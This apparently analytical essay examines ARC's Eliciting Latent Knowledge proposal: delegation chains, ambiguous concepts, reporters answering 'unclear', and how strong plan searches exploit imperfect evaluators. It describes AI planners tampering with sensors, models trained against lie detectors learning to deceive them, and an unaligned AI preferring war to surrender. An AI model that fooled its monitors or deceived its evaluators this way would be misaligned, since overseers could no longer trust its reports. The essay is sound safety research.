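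Dai's main objection concerned corrigibility, which here means that an AI respects its user's current preferences and stays under her control. An AI that also respects her mistakes will do worse than one that optimises for its goal without such limits. For example, she may fail to understand a subtle strategy, and then she can hardly steal it. Christiano replied that he had in mind broader preferences than "start a car company", such as wanting the AI to earn her money and keep her in charge of whatever business earns it, which leaves the strategy to the AI. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writings described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow preferences to argue that the AI was safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete.

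Christiano said that the narrow examples came from a training step in which the AI isn't meant to exceed its overseer, and that otherwise he meant what users would prefer on reflection. Issa Rice, another commenter, listed six ways in which a preference could be "short-term", including how far into the future it extends, how long the person has reflected, and whether the person can follow the reasoning behind an action. Christiano chose two, saying that the preference is about the near future and about the next action rather than a distant goal. Abram Demski objected that an AI serving short-term preferences in that sense would apparently conclude that people want candy and junk food.

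ARC's delegation scheme partly answers this. The owner chooses the person she would most trust to go on deciding for her, rather than the tomorrow she would enjoy most, and that person probably didn't spend the day eating candy. She doesn't have to understand the AI's strategy, because delegates who have had years to learn about it will judge the result. But their verdicts can influence what the AI does today only if M predicts them, so M's predictions must now overcome Dai's problem.

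Taylor's symmetry argument also works only if whatever one side loses, the other gains. War doesn't meet this condition, because both sides can lose everything. Suppose a war would destroy everything with probability one half, and otherwise leave people and a rival AI with half the future each. The AI values only its own share, so it expects 0.25 from war and nothing from surrender. People think a future run by the AI would be worth 40% as much as one of their own, so they expect ½ × (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.35 from war and 0.4 from surrender. So the AI would rather fight than surrender, but people would rather surrender. People have the same weapons as the AI, but their threat to go to war wouldn't work because everyone knows they wouldn't carry it out.

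A real conflict would leave room for bargaining, and people might be able to commit themselves to fighting. Still, caring about what happens to everyone can be a disadvantage against someone who doesn't. The strategy-stealing assumption helps find such disadvantages one at a time, but it doesn't prove that they don't exist.

### Fifty years of handovers

Even if people can afford to wait, they have to stay trustworthy while they do. Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors at each step could take the process off the rails, but they don't estimate how likely this is. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the risk. Suppose that each daily handover goes irrecoverably wrong with probability p, regardless of what happened on other days. The chance that the chain is still sound after n days is

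(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

Fifty years is about 18,260 days. ARC also expects people to keep growing and changing over many generations, so the table includes a longer period.

| Chance of failure per handover | Still sound after 50 years | Still sound after 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 83% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% | 93% |

For a 99% chance of lasting fifty years, the daily risk would have to be below about one in 1.8 million. Confirming a rate that low by testing would be very hard. At one failure per million handovers, testers would on average have to watch one person for more than 2,700 years, or a thousand people for almost three years, to see a single failure, and they would also have to recognise it.

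These figures assume the same independent risk of failure every day, which is unrealistic. The delegates are mostly the same woman, with the same habits and blind spots, so a flaw that doesn't ruin her judgment this week probably won't ruin it next week. Suppose 1% of people have a weakness that gives them a 1% chance of failure each day, and everyone else is immune. The average risk on the first day is one in 10,000, as in the top row of the table. But after fifty years about 99% of chains are still sound, because only the vulnerable people have failed.

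The risk may also change over time. If it starts at one in 10,000 per day but halves every year as the delegates grow wiser, about 93% of chains survive indefinitely. If each delegate is instead slightly worse than the last, the risk grows and the table is too optimistic. Failures may also affect many people at once. If a million owners all rely on copies of the same AI, a 16% survival rate might mean a 16% chance that they all keep sound judgment and an 84% chance that none do, rather than 160,000 of them keeping it and being able to help the others.

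Christiano and colleagues reply that people face the same risk in ordinary life. People's choices have always affected who they will be tomorrow, so their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions has always depended on this kind of "bucket brigade". With an AI carrying out their wishes, they can still be as cautious as before and change as slowly as they like. Christiano and colleagues find it "not at all clear" whether this leads anywhere good, but they consider it basically the same question as without AI. They see no real hope of any solution if people's future selves can't work out what to do, even with many generations to think and whatever tools they build.

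The reply is reasonable, since it would be odd to reject the scheme for a danger that people already live with, but the scheme could make that danger greater. In ordinary life, nobody searches thousands of possible versions of tomorrow for the person who would seem most trustworthy today. ARC recognises that such a search can lead to adverse selection, where the candidate who looks best is unusually likely to choose badly. It suggests that the owner could then delegate to a range of possible people instead of a single favourite.

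The scheme is safer than the table implies because M only forecasts what the delegates in the chain would say, and tomorrow it can start a new chain from the real owner. If M is wrong about what an imagined delegate would say in thirty years, it may choose badly today, but the mistake need not last if today's action is easy to undo. A real change in the owner is worse because every later chain starts from the changed owner.

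### What the AI has to predict

An honest AI could still be unable to run this procedure, because M has to predict what people would say in situations that mostly never happen. Christiano and colleagues give the example of predicting how the owner would answer some question next week if M took one action now and another later. They aren't sure it is reasonable to expect this of an AI, and they think it plausible only because any agent that plans far ahead must consider such possibilities at least implicitly.

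Some of these conditional questions are clear by the standard that worked for diamonds and chairs, which is that people who knew the full story would agree on the answer. "If you lock the door, will I have eaten by this time tomorrow?" easily meets this standard. M may never lock the door, but people know to imagine everything as it is now, except for the lock and whatever follows from it.

A question about what someone would say can also be clear, even if she would be talking about things that nobody now understands. Suppose M predicts that H-limit would say yes to a plan, for reasons involving concepts that people will invent in forty years. The owner couldn't follow those reasons, but she knows what it means for somebody to say yes. The scheme depends on this, because it uses clear facts about what people would say to get information about unclear matters. If the delegate's answer would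 depend on her mood or on the wording of the question, M can give a probability.

M is then doing on purpose what a human simulator does by mistake. The difference is that the delegates in ARC's scheme must get honest answers from M before they speak, so that their judgments rest on what really happens in the worlds they compare and not just on footage. A predicted yes is also worthless if the speaker is an actor, or if somebody has been controlling her neurons. M therefore has to answer honest questions about every delegate as well as predict her words. (A delegate might be corrupted without leaving any sign that such questions could reveal, which is a separate problem.)

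Conditional questions become much harder when other agents are predicting the AI. Suppose a burglar's own AI predicted that M would lock the front door, so he comes in through a window. The owner asks what would have happened if M had left the front door open. She might mean a case where the burglar keeps to his plan and still uses the window, or one where his AI predicts the open door and he walks in through it. People could know everything about that night and still disagree about which case she meant.

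The owner could say which version she wants, but the number of such choices grows quickly when several AI systems are predicting one another. Christiano and colleagues say it is "fairly plausible" that such counterfactuals will remain an open problem for their scheme even if someone solves narrow elicitation. This problem would be serious because the owner would most need to compare plans when AI systems are in conflict.

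Clear questions are also of little use if M doesn't know the answers. Christiano and colleagues don't expect any AI to predict in detail what people will think in the distant future, so if the owner asked what H-limit would say about most things, an honest M would have to say it didn't know. But they argue that M needs to know very little. It can foresee that future people will be unhappy if they end up without power, so it should keep people safe, acquire flexible influence for them, and let them use that influence when they have decided what they want.

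If no AI can gain lasting influence, M can focus on the near future without losing anything. If an unaligned AI can gain such influence, it must be able to judge which actions lead to power many years later, and an equally capable M can use the same reasoning. An unaligned AI must also plan through a long chain of delegates, since it has to acquire resources for future copies of itself, which will acquire more for the copies after them. On this view, M's only extra work is to understand people's immediate preferences about what counts as safe and how they would like to change. Christiano and colleagues expect good results if M is as smart as its unaligned rivals, can reason about people with basic competence, and answers honestly.

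This makes the scheme more believable, but also much simpler than it first appeared. If M can foresee only that H-limit would rather have power than not, her wisdom has no effect on today's choice. In practice, M ranks plans by whether people are all right tomorrow and by how much influence they will have later. The first is mostly a clear question, and the second is often clear too, for example when the influence is money in an account that only they can use.

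Whether people have influence is less clear when an AI manages it for them. Suppose M runs the owner's company. M tells her everything, and she could overrule it at any time, but in twenty years she never has. People who knew all this might still disagree about whether she controls the company. She could ask the clearer question of whether M would stop if she told it to. But that is another conditional question, and the answer could be yes even if M had made sure she would never want it to stop.

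## Keeping the world where the questions stay clear

After M has run the owner's company well for twenty years, she may be rich and healthy but unable to say whether she is still in charge. The sufficiency argument depends on the assumption that no good future is unclear in such ways. Christiano and colleagues write that once it is ambiguous whether people are "alive, healthy, happy, etc.", something has already gone wrong.

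One can read this as a forecast about good futures, as a policy of putting off changes that would make the questions unclear, or as a duty on the AI to keep other people and other AI systems from making them unclear. The three readings require very different things of the AI, and the evidence against the forecast doesn't count equally against the policy.

### A forecast, a policy or a duty

The sentence reads most naturally as a forecast that no good future contains such border cases. This reading requires almost nothing extra of the AI. If the AI can't give a clear answer about a plan, the owner picks another and gives up no good future. But the forecast is easy to refute, since a single good future with a border case would disprove it.

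Under this policy, the AI sets aside plans that would make it unclear whether people are alive and well, even if those plans might be good, and leaves them for wiser people to reconsider. This takes more work, because the AI has to predict both how people will fare and whether everyone who knew the full story would agree about it. But the policy rests on a weaker claim, since the owner has to believe only that some clear future is good enough to live in for a long time and within the AI's reach, not that every good future is clear. Christiano and colleagues lean this way when they accept a future in which AI systems "mostly wait".

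In the discussion under ARC's announcement, Xu wrote that he wanted AI systems to keep people in a "locally understandable environment". But a policy binds only the AI that follows it, and other people or their AIs may make the world strange. To prevent that, the owner's AI would need to know what they are planning, be strong enough to stop them, and have some right to do so. Such a right is hard to justify when nobody is attacking the owner. For example, a neighbour who has his own brain rebuilt creates a border case without doing anything to her.

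The duty is lighter because it applies only locally. The AI can keep the owner's home, food and doctors ordinary while factories on another continent operate in ways that nobody understands. For changes that come too fast, Christiano and colleagues suggest fairly mild measures, such as shielding people from some of them or agreeing with other AIs to slow them down. They mainly want people who take the cautious path to stay competitive "rather than being relegated to irrelevance". On this view, the neighbour may do what he likes with his brain, as long as he doesn't gain so much power that the owner has to copy him to keep up. Whether the AI can prevent that depends on the strategy-stealing assumption. If rebuilt minds outcompete ordinary ones, the AI must either restrain the neighbour or let the owner fall behind.

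### Hard cases about life and health

A ventilator can keep a patient's skin warm and her heart beating after her whole brain has permanently stopped working. Many countries' laws count her as dead, but some families and religious communities don't. New Jersey doesn't let doctors declare death on the basis of the brain alone if this would violate the patient's religious beliefs, so the same patient could be legally dead in Pennsylvania and alive in New Jersey. The two sides may agree on every medical fact, and even a complete scan wouldn't settle their disagreement, so the question is unclear and not just hard to check.

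Her case partly supports ARC's view, since nobody gets into this state unless something has gone badly wrong for them. But the world around her may be going well. Before hospitals had ventilators, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain usually failed within minutes of one another, so hardly anyone had to ask which of them mattered. Doctors made the question unclear by getting better at saving people. A good future with accidents and even better machines may contain more such patients than the present.

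Borderline cases such as brain death don't stop the owner from asking whether a town is safe. If the town has 100,000 residents and three of them are brain-dead, the number alive is 100,000 or 99,997, depending on how death is defined. A plan that poisoned the water would make both figures far lower. She can also ask how many people the plan would injure, which is clear under either definition. So the forecast is roughly right about populations, even though it is wrong about some individuals.

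Advanced dementia raises a different difficulty. Imagine a woman who no longer recognises her children but enjoys music and ice cream. Ten years ago she wrote that if she ever reached this state, she would want her doctors to let the next infection kill her. She is clearly alive and ill. Whether her life is going well depends on how much weight her earlier judgment should have against her present contentment, and people who know her whole history still disagree about that. Being alive, being healthy and being happy don't always go together, so somebody has to tell an AI that looks after her which of them to serve.

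Because both patients are ill, a defender of the forecast can say that something went wrong first. This defence doesn't work for changes that people choose. Suppose a healthy violinist has a surgeon replace a little of her brain every year with a device that does the same job and improves her memory for music. Nobody hurts or deceives her, and she gets what she asked for. After fifteen years, some of her friends think she is the same woman with a better memory. Others think she gradually died and was replaced by someone very like her.

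A reporter would probably flag the violinist anyway, because ARC lists tiny computers in someone's neurons as a reason to distrust footage that looks fine. Nobody is impersonating her, but if the owner asked whether she behaves as she does for the usual reasons, an honest answer would be no, or at best unclear. The policy in her case is to wait, which is sensible because she stays healthy in the meantime and people may one day understand minds well enough to settle the question.

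Waiting works less well if the surgeon offers the same device to a woman with early dementia. Without it, she will be like the patient with the ice cream in a few years, but with it, her friends will argue about whether she survived. Either way, there will be no clear answer in ten years that she has survived, so postponing the device means choosing one borderline case over another. An honest reporter can tell her what each choice involves, but she and her family have to decide, as families do now.

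### If only the delegates need clear answers

ARC's argument may not need clear answers about any of these people. In the delegation scheme, the owner uses clear answers to compare the people she might be tomorrow. She would never pick a brain-dead patient to decide for her, whatever we call the patient's condition. So it might be enough for questions about her possible delegates to stay clear, no matter how strange everyone else becomes.

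This reply deals with illness quite well. Suppose the owner learns that she has early dementia. If she keeps choosing tomorrow's self out of habit, she will eventually hand over to a self whose competence is in doubt. But Christiano and colleagues let her choose another person, so she can pass the job to her sister while she is still clearly fit to do so. She would have to do this early, perhaps years before anyone could say that her judgment had failed.

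The reply also makes the policy much less restrictive, because the AI has to keep life recognisable only for a line of trusted people, not for everyone. The violinist could have her device now, as long as somebody unaltered remains to make the long-term decisions.

But most of the people a plan affects will never be anyone's delegate. Suppose a plan would give ten thousand hospital patients a treatment that leaves them contented but so changed that nobody can say whether they are still the same people. The owner's own tomorrow looks fine, but she also cares about strangers. Christiano and colleagues expect the AI to take care of the basics according to people's current moral views, which usually include concern for strangers. If the owner asks how the patients will fare, the honest answer is "unclear". A wiser delegate might understand what the treatment does to them, and M is supposed to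 predict that delegate's opinion before it acts. But M can foresee little of what the delegate will think, beyond her wish not to be powerless, and the patients may be beyond help by the time she exists and can object.

So the reply narrows the questions that must stay clear, but not to questions about the delegates alone. The owner needs clear answers about her delegates every day, and about everyone else before the AI does something irreversible to them.

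### Only a clear yes passes

In practice, the owner applies the policy by asking the reporter whether people will be safe under a plan. The reporter may answer yes, no or unclear, and the owner accepts the plan only if the answer is a clear yes. An honest reporter might also answer "I don't know" because it can't predict what will happen, and the owner doesn't accept the plan in that case either.

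Suppose the planner proposes 1,000 plans, of which 700 are clearly safe, 250 are clearly unsafe and 50 are unclear. A perfect reporter would pass only the 700. A reporter that classifies all the clear plans correctly but labels a tenth of the unclear ones clearly safe would pass 705 plans, 5 of them (about 0.7%) by mistake. Some of those five might turn out to be harmless, but none should have passed. A reporter that could only output yes or no, and that split the unclear plans evenly, would pass 725 plans, 25 of them (3.4%) by mistake.

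The error rate depends on the world as well as the reporter. In the table below, the reporter and the 250 unsafe plans stay the same, but more of the safe plans turn into unclear ones, as might happen if fewer and fewer lives fitted familiar descriptions.

| Clearly safe | Unclear | Accepted | Mistakes | Mistakes among accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 50 | 705 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 400 | 350 | 435 | 35 | 8% |
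| 50 | 700 | 120 | 70 | 58% |

The reporter is no worse in the bottom row than in the top one, but the same check becomes less useful as border cases become more common. This is a strong reason for the AI to keep ordinary life recognisable. The figures are also based on the owner picking at random from the plans that pass, and a planner that searches for high scores may choose plans near the border far more often.

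The rule works only if at least one plan gets a clear yes. Doing nothing counts as a plan, and for the woman with early dementia it fails just as the device does. The owner needs some way to choose when no plan passes, and the rule doesn't provide one. It also excludes good plans along with bad ones, while less careful rivals can still use those plans. Each change in a series might get a clear yes even though the combined result is unclear. Somebody also has to judge whether a case is unclear, and people on both sides of a dispute often think the answer is obvious.

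### Whether a method can know where to stop

The rule works only if the reporter answers "unclear" when it should. Alex Flint and Adam Shimi, two researchers who responded to ARC's request for feedback, doubted that training on easy cases could teach it to do this.

*Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, a short post based on conversations with Flint, Shimi and John Wentworth, gives the intuition behind this doubt. People revise their concepts when they meet something new enough, and the revision depends on their values. ARC hoped that asking only factual questions, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, would avoid the need to teach the AI human values. The post claims that such questions can't determine how people's concepts should extend to situations far from the training cases.

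Flint and Shimi give the example of a paragliding event where the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a valid licence. The organisers could reasonably have classified this pilot in several ways, and they chose one based on what they wanted the distinction for.

Their main argument concerns any method for extending a concept automatically. They start from an "easy set" E, the cases in which people can answer a question perfectly. The method receives a predictor and a finite number of labelled cases from E, and it returns a reporter that has to meet two conditions:

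- Safety: the reporter never says yes when the true answer is no, though it may say no when the true answer is yes.
- Generalisation: the reporter says yes in at least one case outside E.

Both conditions sound modest, but together they let people apply the method to its own output. Suppose the first reporter says yes in a new case. The safety condition guarantees that this is correct, so people can add the case to the easy set as if they had labelled it themselves. They now have a larger set, E₁. Running the method again gives a reporter that says yes in some case outside E₁, and so on:

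E ⊂ E₁ ⊂ E₂ ⊂ …

Each set is bigger than the last and none contains an error. Flint and Shimi assume that researchers can always find a predictor that has learned something useful about the cases not yet covered. If so, the process would continue until it covered every case. A finite set of labels from ordinary vaults would then determine what "the diamond is in the vault" means in situations nobody has imagined.

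Flint and Shimi find this implausible. In strange enough situations, extending a concept means deciding what would serve people's purposes, and the data contained no information about those purposes. A method could avoid the problem by stopping early, but it would then have to recognise when people would want to revise the concept, which also depends on their purposes. They suspect that no method can meet both conditions using a finite set of easy cases. They looked for a formal proof but did not find one, and they warned that either half of their reasoning might be mistaken.

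One commenter replied that a concept doesn't need an answer for every case. If something takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, the reporter can output "ambiguous". People who want a future in which nobody is burning in a volcano don't have to classify every arrangement of molecules as a person or not a person. A planner can follow the same rule of accepting only a clear yes, and aim for a future where clearly nobody is.

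Another commenter pointed out that Flint and Shimi meant to consider only cases with an objective answer. If that restriction excludes the ambiguous cases, it is less surprising that a method could cover all the rest. If it doesn't, there was never much reason to expect that a suitable predictor could always be found.

The process may also stop at a smaller set. One commenter suggested that any set of examples is surrounded by a region that is "definitely not going too far", which includes at least whatever follows logically from the examples, and that the method could stop at its edge. Even if the set grows forever, it may not cover much. Flint and Shimi also discuss a program that decides whether Hungarian essays are about astrology. A commenter imagined a version that can handle essays of up to 100,000 characters and, in each round, learns to delete one more space from the end of a longer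 essay before trying again. It would keep answering new cases forever, but each would be an essay it could already handle, with spaces added at the end.

Errors would also build up, because later rounds would treat any false yes as a fact. If each round has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding a false yes, the chance that 1,000 rounds add none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the comments, a co-author accepted that perfect accuracy was unreasonable to demand. But Flint and Shimi suspected that a much weaker guarantee would still allow the same kind of repetition.

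The replies refute the claim that any safe extension must go all the way, since a reporter can be very useful without doing so. They are less convincing about how the reporter would determine where to stop. A case from the same discussion shows why. A surgical robot plans to turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve, because life on Earth uses molecules with a particular handedness and no existing food could sustain a mirrored dog. Its owner has never heard of this and asks only whether the dog will be healthy. Nobody would mind if a diamond were mirrored in the same way, or if the dog simply turned around.

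The owner could have asked whether the dog would be able to eat. But somebody has to think of that question first, as with the tampered sensors in *Is ELK enough?* The author who raised the case thought the reporter would need to know what people value about dogs.

The reporter could treat any mirror-imaging as going too far and answer "unclear" about both the dog and the diamond. The author agreed that this would be reasonable, but found it hard to see how a reporter would learn it unaided. Simply banning all very sophisticated plans would put careful people at a disadvantage. Still, the rule works fairly well even when the reporter is too cautious. If it calls a mirrored diamond unclear, the owner loses one harmless plan, so it can stop well short of the true border and needs only a rough idea of where that is.

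Another commenter thought that ordinary training data might supply this rough idea. If every pilot in the data is either both licensed and experienced or neither, a reporter can detect that the foreign pilot has experience but no licence, and decline to answer. But it has to treat licences and experience as the relevant features, even if all the unlicensed beginners in the data happen to be called John, Sarah or Kelly. It must also still answer in some unfamiliar cases, such as when the diamond is in a new corner of the vault.

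## What a strong search over plans does to the answers

In the earlier examples, the owner picked at random from the plans that passed her check, and an imperfect reporter was good enough as long as most plans were clearly safe. But people build powerful planners to find a working plan when almost no plan works. In such a task, a reporter can be right about nearly all plans and still be almost always wrong about the one she ends up with.

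### Rare errors and rare successes

Let g be the fraction of all possible plans that truly succeed, and suppose the reporter passes every one of them. Let e be the fraction that fail but pass anyway, because the reporter wrongly approves them. If the planner picks at random from the plans that pass, the chance that it picks a bad one is

P(bad) = e / (e + g).

Suppose e is one in a million, so the reporter wrongly passes 1,000 plans in every billion. The table shows how much the outcome depends on the number of good plans.

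| Plans that truly succeed | Good plans per billion | Bad plans that pass, per billion | Chance that the chosen plan is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |

Doctors see the same effect when they screen for a rare disease and most positive results come from healthy people. The chance of a bad plan stays below 1% only if e is less than g/99, so the reporter must improve about as fast as the task gets harder.

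A commenter on ARC's announcement questioned why a planner would tamper. If a faked vault and a real one look equally good, they argued, the search doesn't favour the fake, and presumably few sequences of actions lead to it. Christiano replied that faking success stays about equally difficult whatever the task, while real success gets harder as tasks become more ambitious. A planner that can make a screen show a diamond needs little extra skill to make it show a cured patient, but curing the patient is much harder than locking a door. In the table, this means that g falls as tasks become more ambitious, while e stays the same.

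The commenter accepted this for ambitious tasks, but said he had been thinking of the vault, where the diamond starts out in the right place. Christiano expected even guarding the diamond to get harder, because the thieves would get better. He didn't know whether some finite level of skill would be enough to stop any thief, or whether reaching that level would be harder than rigging the sensors.

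The formula doesn't include the number of plans the planner considers, which matters when the planner takes the highest-scoring plan instead of picking one at random. Suppose one plan in a million fools the reporter so thoroughly that it scores higher than any plan that doesn't fool it. The planner will then choose such a plan whenever it comes across one. The chance of that is 0.1% if the planner looks at 1,000 plans, 63% if it looks at a million, and 99.995% if it looks at ten million.

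Reviewing plans one at a time doesn't help. An owner who rejects each plan that fails her check, and asks for another until one passes, still faces the odds in the table.

### Errors in the reporter

A true direct translator makes no errors on clear questions about things the predictor has worked out, so wrong answers to those questions no longer let bad plans through, however rare good plans are. This is the simplest reply to the calculation, and it helps explain why ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case and isn't satisfied with a reporter that is usually honest. Christiano and colleagues hoped that honest answers would let people keep the same powerful search without giving the AI a reason to undermine the sensors.

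It is hard to know that one has such a reporter. If only one plan in 100 million succeeds, the owner needs an error rate of about one in 10 billion. To be 95% confident of that by testing, she would have to check about 30 billion randomly chosen plans, know the truth about each, and find no mistakes. Even then, a later planner might use kinds of plan that the test didn't include. Showing that a reporter is perfect would therefore require an argument about how the training works, which nobody has yet supplied.

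An easier precaution is to train many reporters and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. ARC recommended this in the same discussion, provided that nobody selects the reporters for sounding alarming. If two reporters each wrongly pass one plan in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly pass one plan in a million. If one in ten of each reporter's mistakes is shared with the other, both will wrongly pass one in 10,000. A strong search for plans that both reporters pass will still find the ones they wrongly pass. Extra reporters also reject some good plans, which lowers g.

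How people use the reporter matters as well as its accuracy. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, considers a "helper" model that oversees a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper's faults if training rewards it for the helper's approval, or if it understands its situation well enough to know the helper is there. The risk is smaller if the main system pursues a goal that has little to do with the helper's output. The risk also depends on how much computation the main system can use to find a fault.

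Suppose the owner's planner designs locks on their engineering merits, and she questions the reporter once, about the finished design. If the reporter says no, she investigates instead of just asking for another design. A plan that fools the reporter then has no advantage over other plans, so the reporter's faults will matter about as often as they do for plans in general. This protection weakens each time she responds to a "no" by having the planner try again.

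### Experiments on evaluators under pressure

In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when people select a language model's answers with an imperfect evaluator. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's judgments. They then selected for answers that a proxy scored highly and checked how the gold model scored those answers.

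The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, the gain in gold score roughly followed

gain = αd − βd².

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which is about ln n − 1 when n is large. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies trained on more data did better.

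This formula makes the damage from sampling look mild. If the gain peaked at n = 1,000, it wouldn't fall back to zero until n reached about 50 billion, far more than the researchers tried. But the proxies made many ordinary errors, spread over many answers, so the curve is a poor guide to a reporter that is disastrously wrong about one plan in a million and right about the rest.

In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave ran a test closer to the reporter's situation. They added a lie detector to the step in which an evaluator compares a language model's answers, so that the evaluator favoured a deceptive answer unless the detector caught it. The training data contained about 65,000 examples with truthful and deceptive versions of an answer. Cundy and Gleave wanted to know whether the trained model would become honest or learn to lie in ways the detector missed.

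Training with a lie detector made the model honest in some cases and deceptive in others. When the model tried out new answers during training and got rewards for those that passed the detector, it could learn to evade it, and in some runs it was deceptive more than 85% of the time. It became honest if the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. When it learned only from a fixed set of answers, it was deceptive less than 25% of the time with detectors of realistic accuracy.

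These results fit the calculation quite well. Trying out new answers is a search for whatever passes, and it did the most harm when the detector was weak and nothing restrained the search. But the results also count against the view that any search will defeat any evaluator, since a good but imperfect detector was enough to produce honesty in some runs. The models in this experiment were ordinary language models, much less able to look for faults than the planner in ARC's worst case.

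In a more recent example, the search exploits a plan evaluator by leaving things out. Manchuliantsau (2026), in *Win by Silence*, studied a program that scores business plans written by a language model. Each plan is a series of steps, and each step has a cost and a chance of success. Deleting step k and joining up the steps on either side changes the score by

Δₖ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ₋₁) × [cₖ + (1 − pₖ)Rₖ₊₁],

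where cₖ is the cost of the step, pₖ is its chance of success and Rₖ₊₁ is the expected value of everything after it. The product at the front is the chance of getting as far as step k.

Suppose the first step of a business plan is to get a licence, which costs 1 and succeeds 80% of the time, and the rest of the plan is worth 10. A plan that includes this step scores 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. A plan that omits it scores 10, although the business still needs the licence.

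All 57 deletions that Manchuliantsau examined changed the score by the predicted amount, as expected of an algebraic identity. Each of the 26 plans had at least one deletion that raised its score. More interestingly, an optimizer that was free to restructure the plans found higher-scoring versions when told only to seek a higher score, without anyone describing the flaw to it.

The vault's owner has some protection against this trick. Her predictor forecasts what a sequence of actions would cause, so it should forecast that a plan without a licence ends with the shop closed. She is more exposed if she judges plans from written summaries.

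### Searches that end at the border

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called a related problem *edge instantiation*. He argued that for most goals people might write down, the highest-scoring solution is an extreme one that they would find bizarre. A powerful enough optimizer with the goal of producing smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiling faces.

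Some of these extremes involve no unclear concept. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduces a method for limiting such searches, mentions an AI that reduces cancer by making some other fatal disease more common. "How many people have cancer?" is still a clear question, and an honest reporter answers it correctly. The owner asked only about cancer, and she would have caught the plan by also asking how many people would die.

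Microscopic faces are a hard case for the concept of a smile, because people formed it from human faces and never had to decide whether a pattern of molecules counts. Nothing keeps a search for the largest number of smiles close to the human cases, which is why Charlie Steiner objected to treating "the same diamond" as a plain fact about the world.

Steiner compared ARC's reliance on human concepts to a method of approximation in physics. To calculate a planet's orbit, one can start with a perfect ellipse around the sun and then correct for the pulls of the other planets, as long as the corrections are small. Likewise, one can treat human concepts as exact and deal with exceptions as they arise, as long as the exceptions are rare. But a planner picks the plans that score highest, and those may be the ones where the exceptions matter most.

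Even a reporter that fully meets ARC's formal goal could approve plans that lead to border cases, because the goal allows either answer in those cases. If one plan in 100 truly succeeds, one in 1,000 leads to a border case, and the reporter says yes to both kinds, then about 9% of the chosen plans will be border cases. The owner needs a reporter that says "unclear" in such cases, which ARC's definition of success doesn't require.

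Even if the reporter recognises every border case, a strong search still pushes plans towards the border. Suppose the planner has to find the cheapest way to run a care home in which the residents are clearly well. The search will cut heating, staff and visits until one more cut would change the answer from a clear yes. The residents end up barely on the safe side, and a small error about where the border lies, or an unusually cold winter, would put them across it. The owner can avoid this by asking for a wide margin, or by not having the planner cut costs as far as possible.

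Questions about causes also help. If the owner asks whether a smile appeared because something pleased a person, the answer is no for the microscopic faces and for most of the other bizarre extremes, because only an unusual process would produce them. A planner would then have to look for plans in which the ordinary explanation barely holds. Steiner's objection applies to those plans too, but they are much closer to ordinary life than a world full of microscopic faces.

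### What the predictor never worked out

A bad plan can also pass when the reporter makes no mistake. *Is ELK enough?* describes two plans where this can happen, one that feeds the sensors a permanent simulation and one that builds a smarter AI. Both can pass because the predictor no longer keeps track of the real diamond.

With the simulation, the predictor can take this shortcut only if it knows that the simulation will never end. It must therefore have worked out that the sensors no longer show the room, so a question about tampering exposes the plan. With the smarter AI, the predictor may not have worked that out, and may foresee only that the footage will look normal. *Is ELK enough?* compares it to a person about to play chess against Magnus Carlsen. She can't predict his next move, but she can predict that she will lose. To catch this plan, the owner would have to ask whether it builds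 an AI that could tamper with the sensors.

Predictors of this kind would be accurate and efficient, so someone who wants a guarantee can't rule them out, though the post doesn't claim they are likely.

The usual reply, that an AI can't exploit information it doesn't have, fails if the planner has information that the predictor lacks. One commenter under the post compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the essay alone. The planner has information about how it chose a plan, while a separate predictor receives only the resulting actions. The commenter preferred a single network that does most of its computation in shared layers and has small separate outputs for predicting, planning and reporting, so that the reporter can use nearly all the information that went into the plan.

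A brute-force planner tries every sequence of actions and keeps whichever ones lead to good forecasts. It can select a plan that builds a dishonest AI, perhaps without any part of the system representing the dishonesty, much as natural selection can produce camouflage in an insect that has no idea what a bird sees. The principle that an AI can't exploit what it doesn't know holds for deliberate schemes, but a search can select such a plan without one.

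However, a predictor's ignorance alone rarely produces a convincing fake. Suppose the predictor expects a plan to guard the diamond when the plan would really rig the camera. In ARC's discussion, Christiano pointed out that planning with such a predictor shouldn't lead to successful tampering. Rigging a camera well requires getting many details right, and those details aren't the ones that matter for guarding a diamond. The search only adjusts the plan to improve the guarding, so any tampering would probably be clumsy.

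The smarter AI is dangerous because it would work out those details itself. The planner only has to find a plan that builds it, and the predictor only has to know that it is competent and will keep the footage looking normal. Christiano thought this kind of delegation made elicitation harder but also gave researchers ways to approach it. If the first AI reasons in detail about what the second one believes, researchers could use the same methods to elicit the second AI's beliefs. If it reasons only in outline ("it is clever, so it will succeed"), researchers could treat the outline as a shortcut and train the first AI to give the answers it would have reached by reasoning in full.

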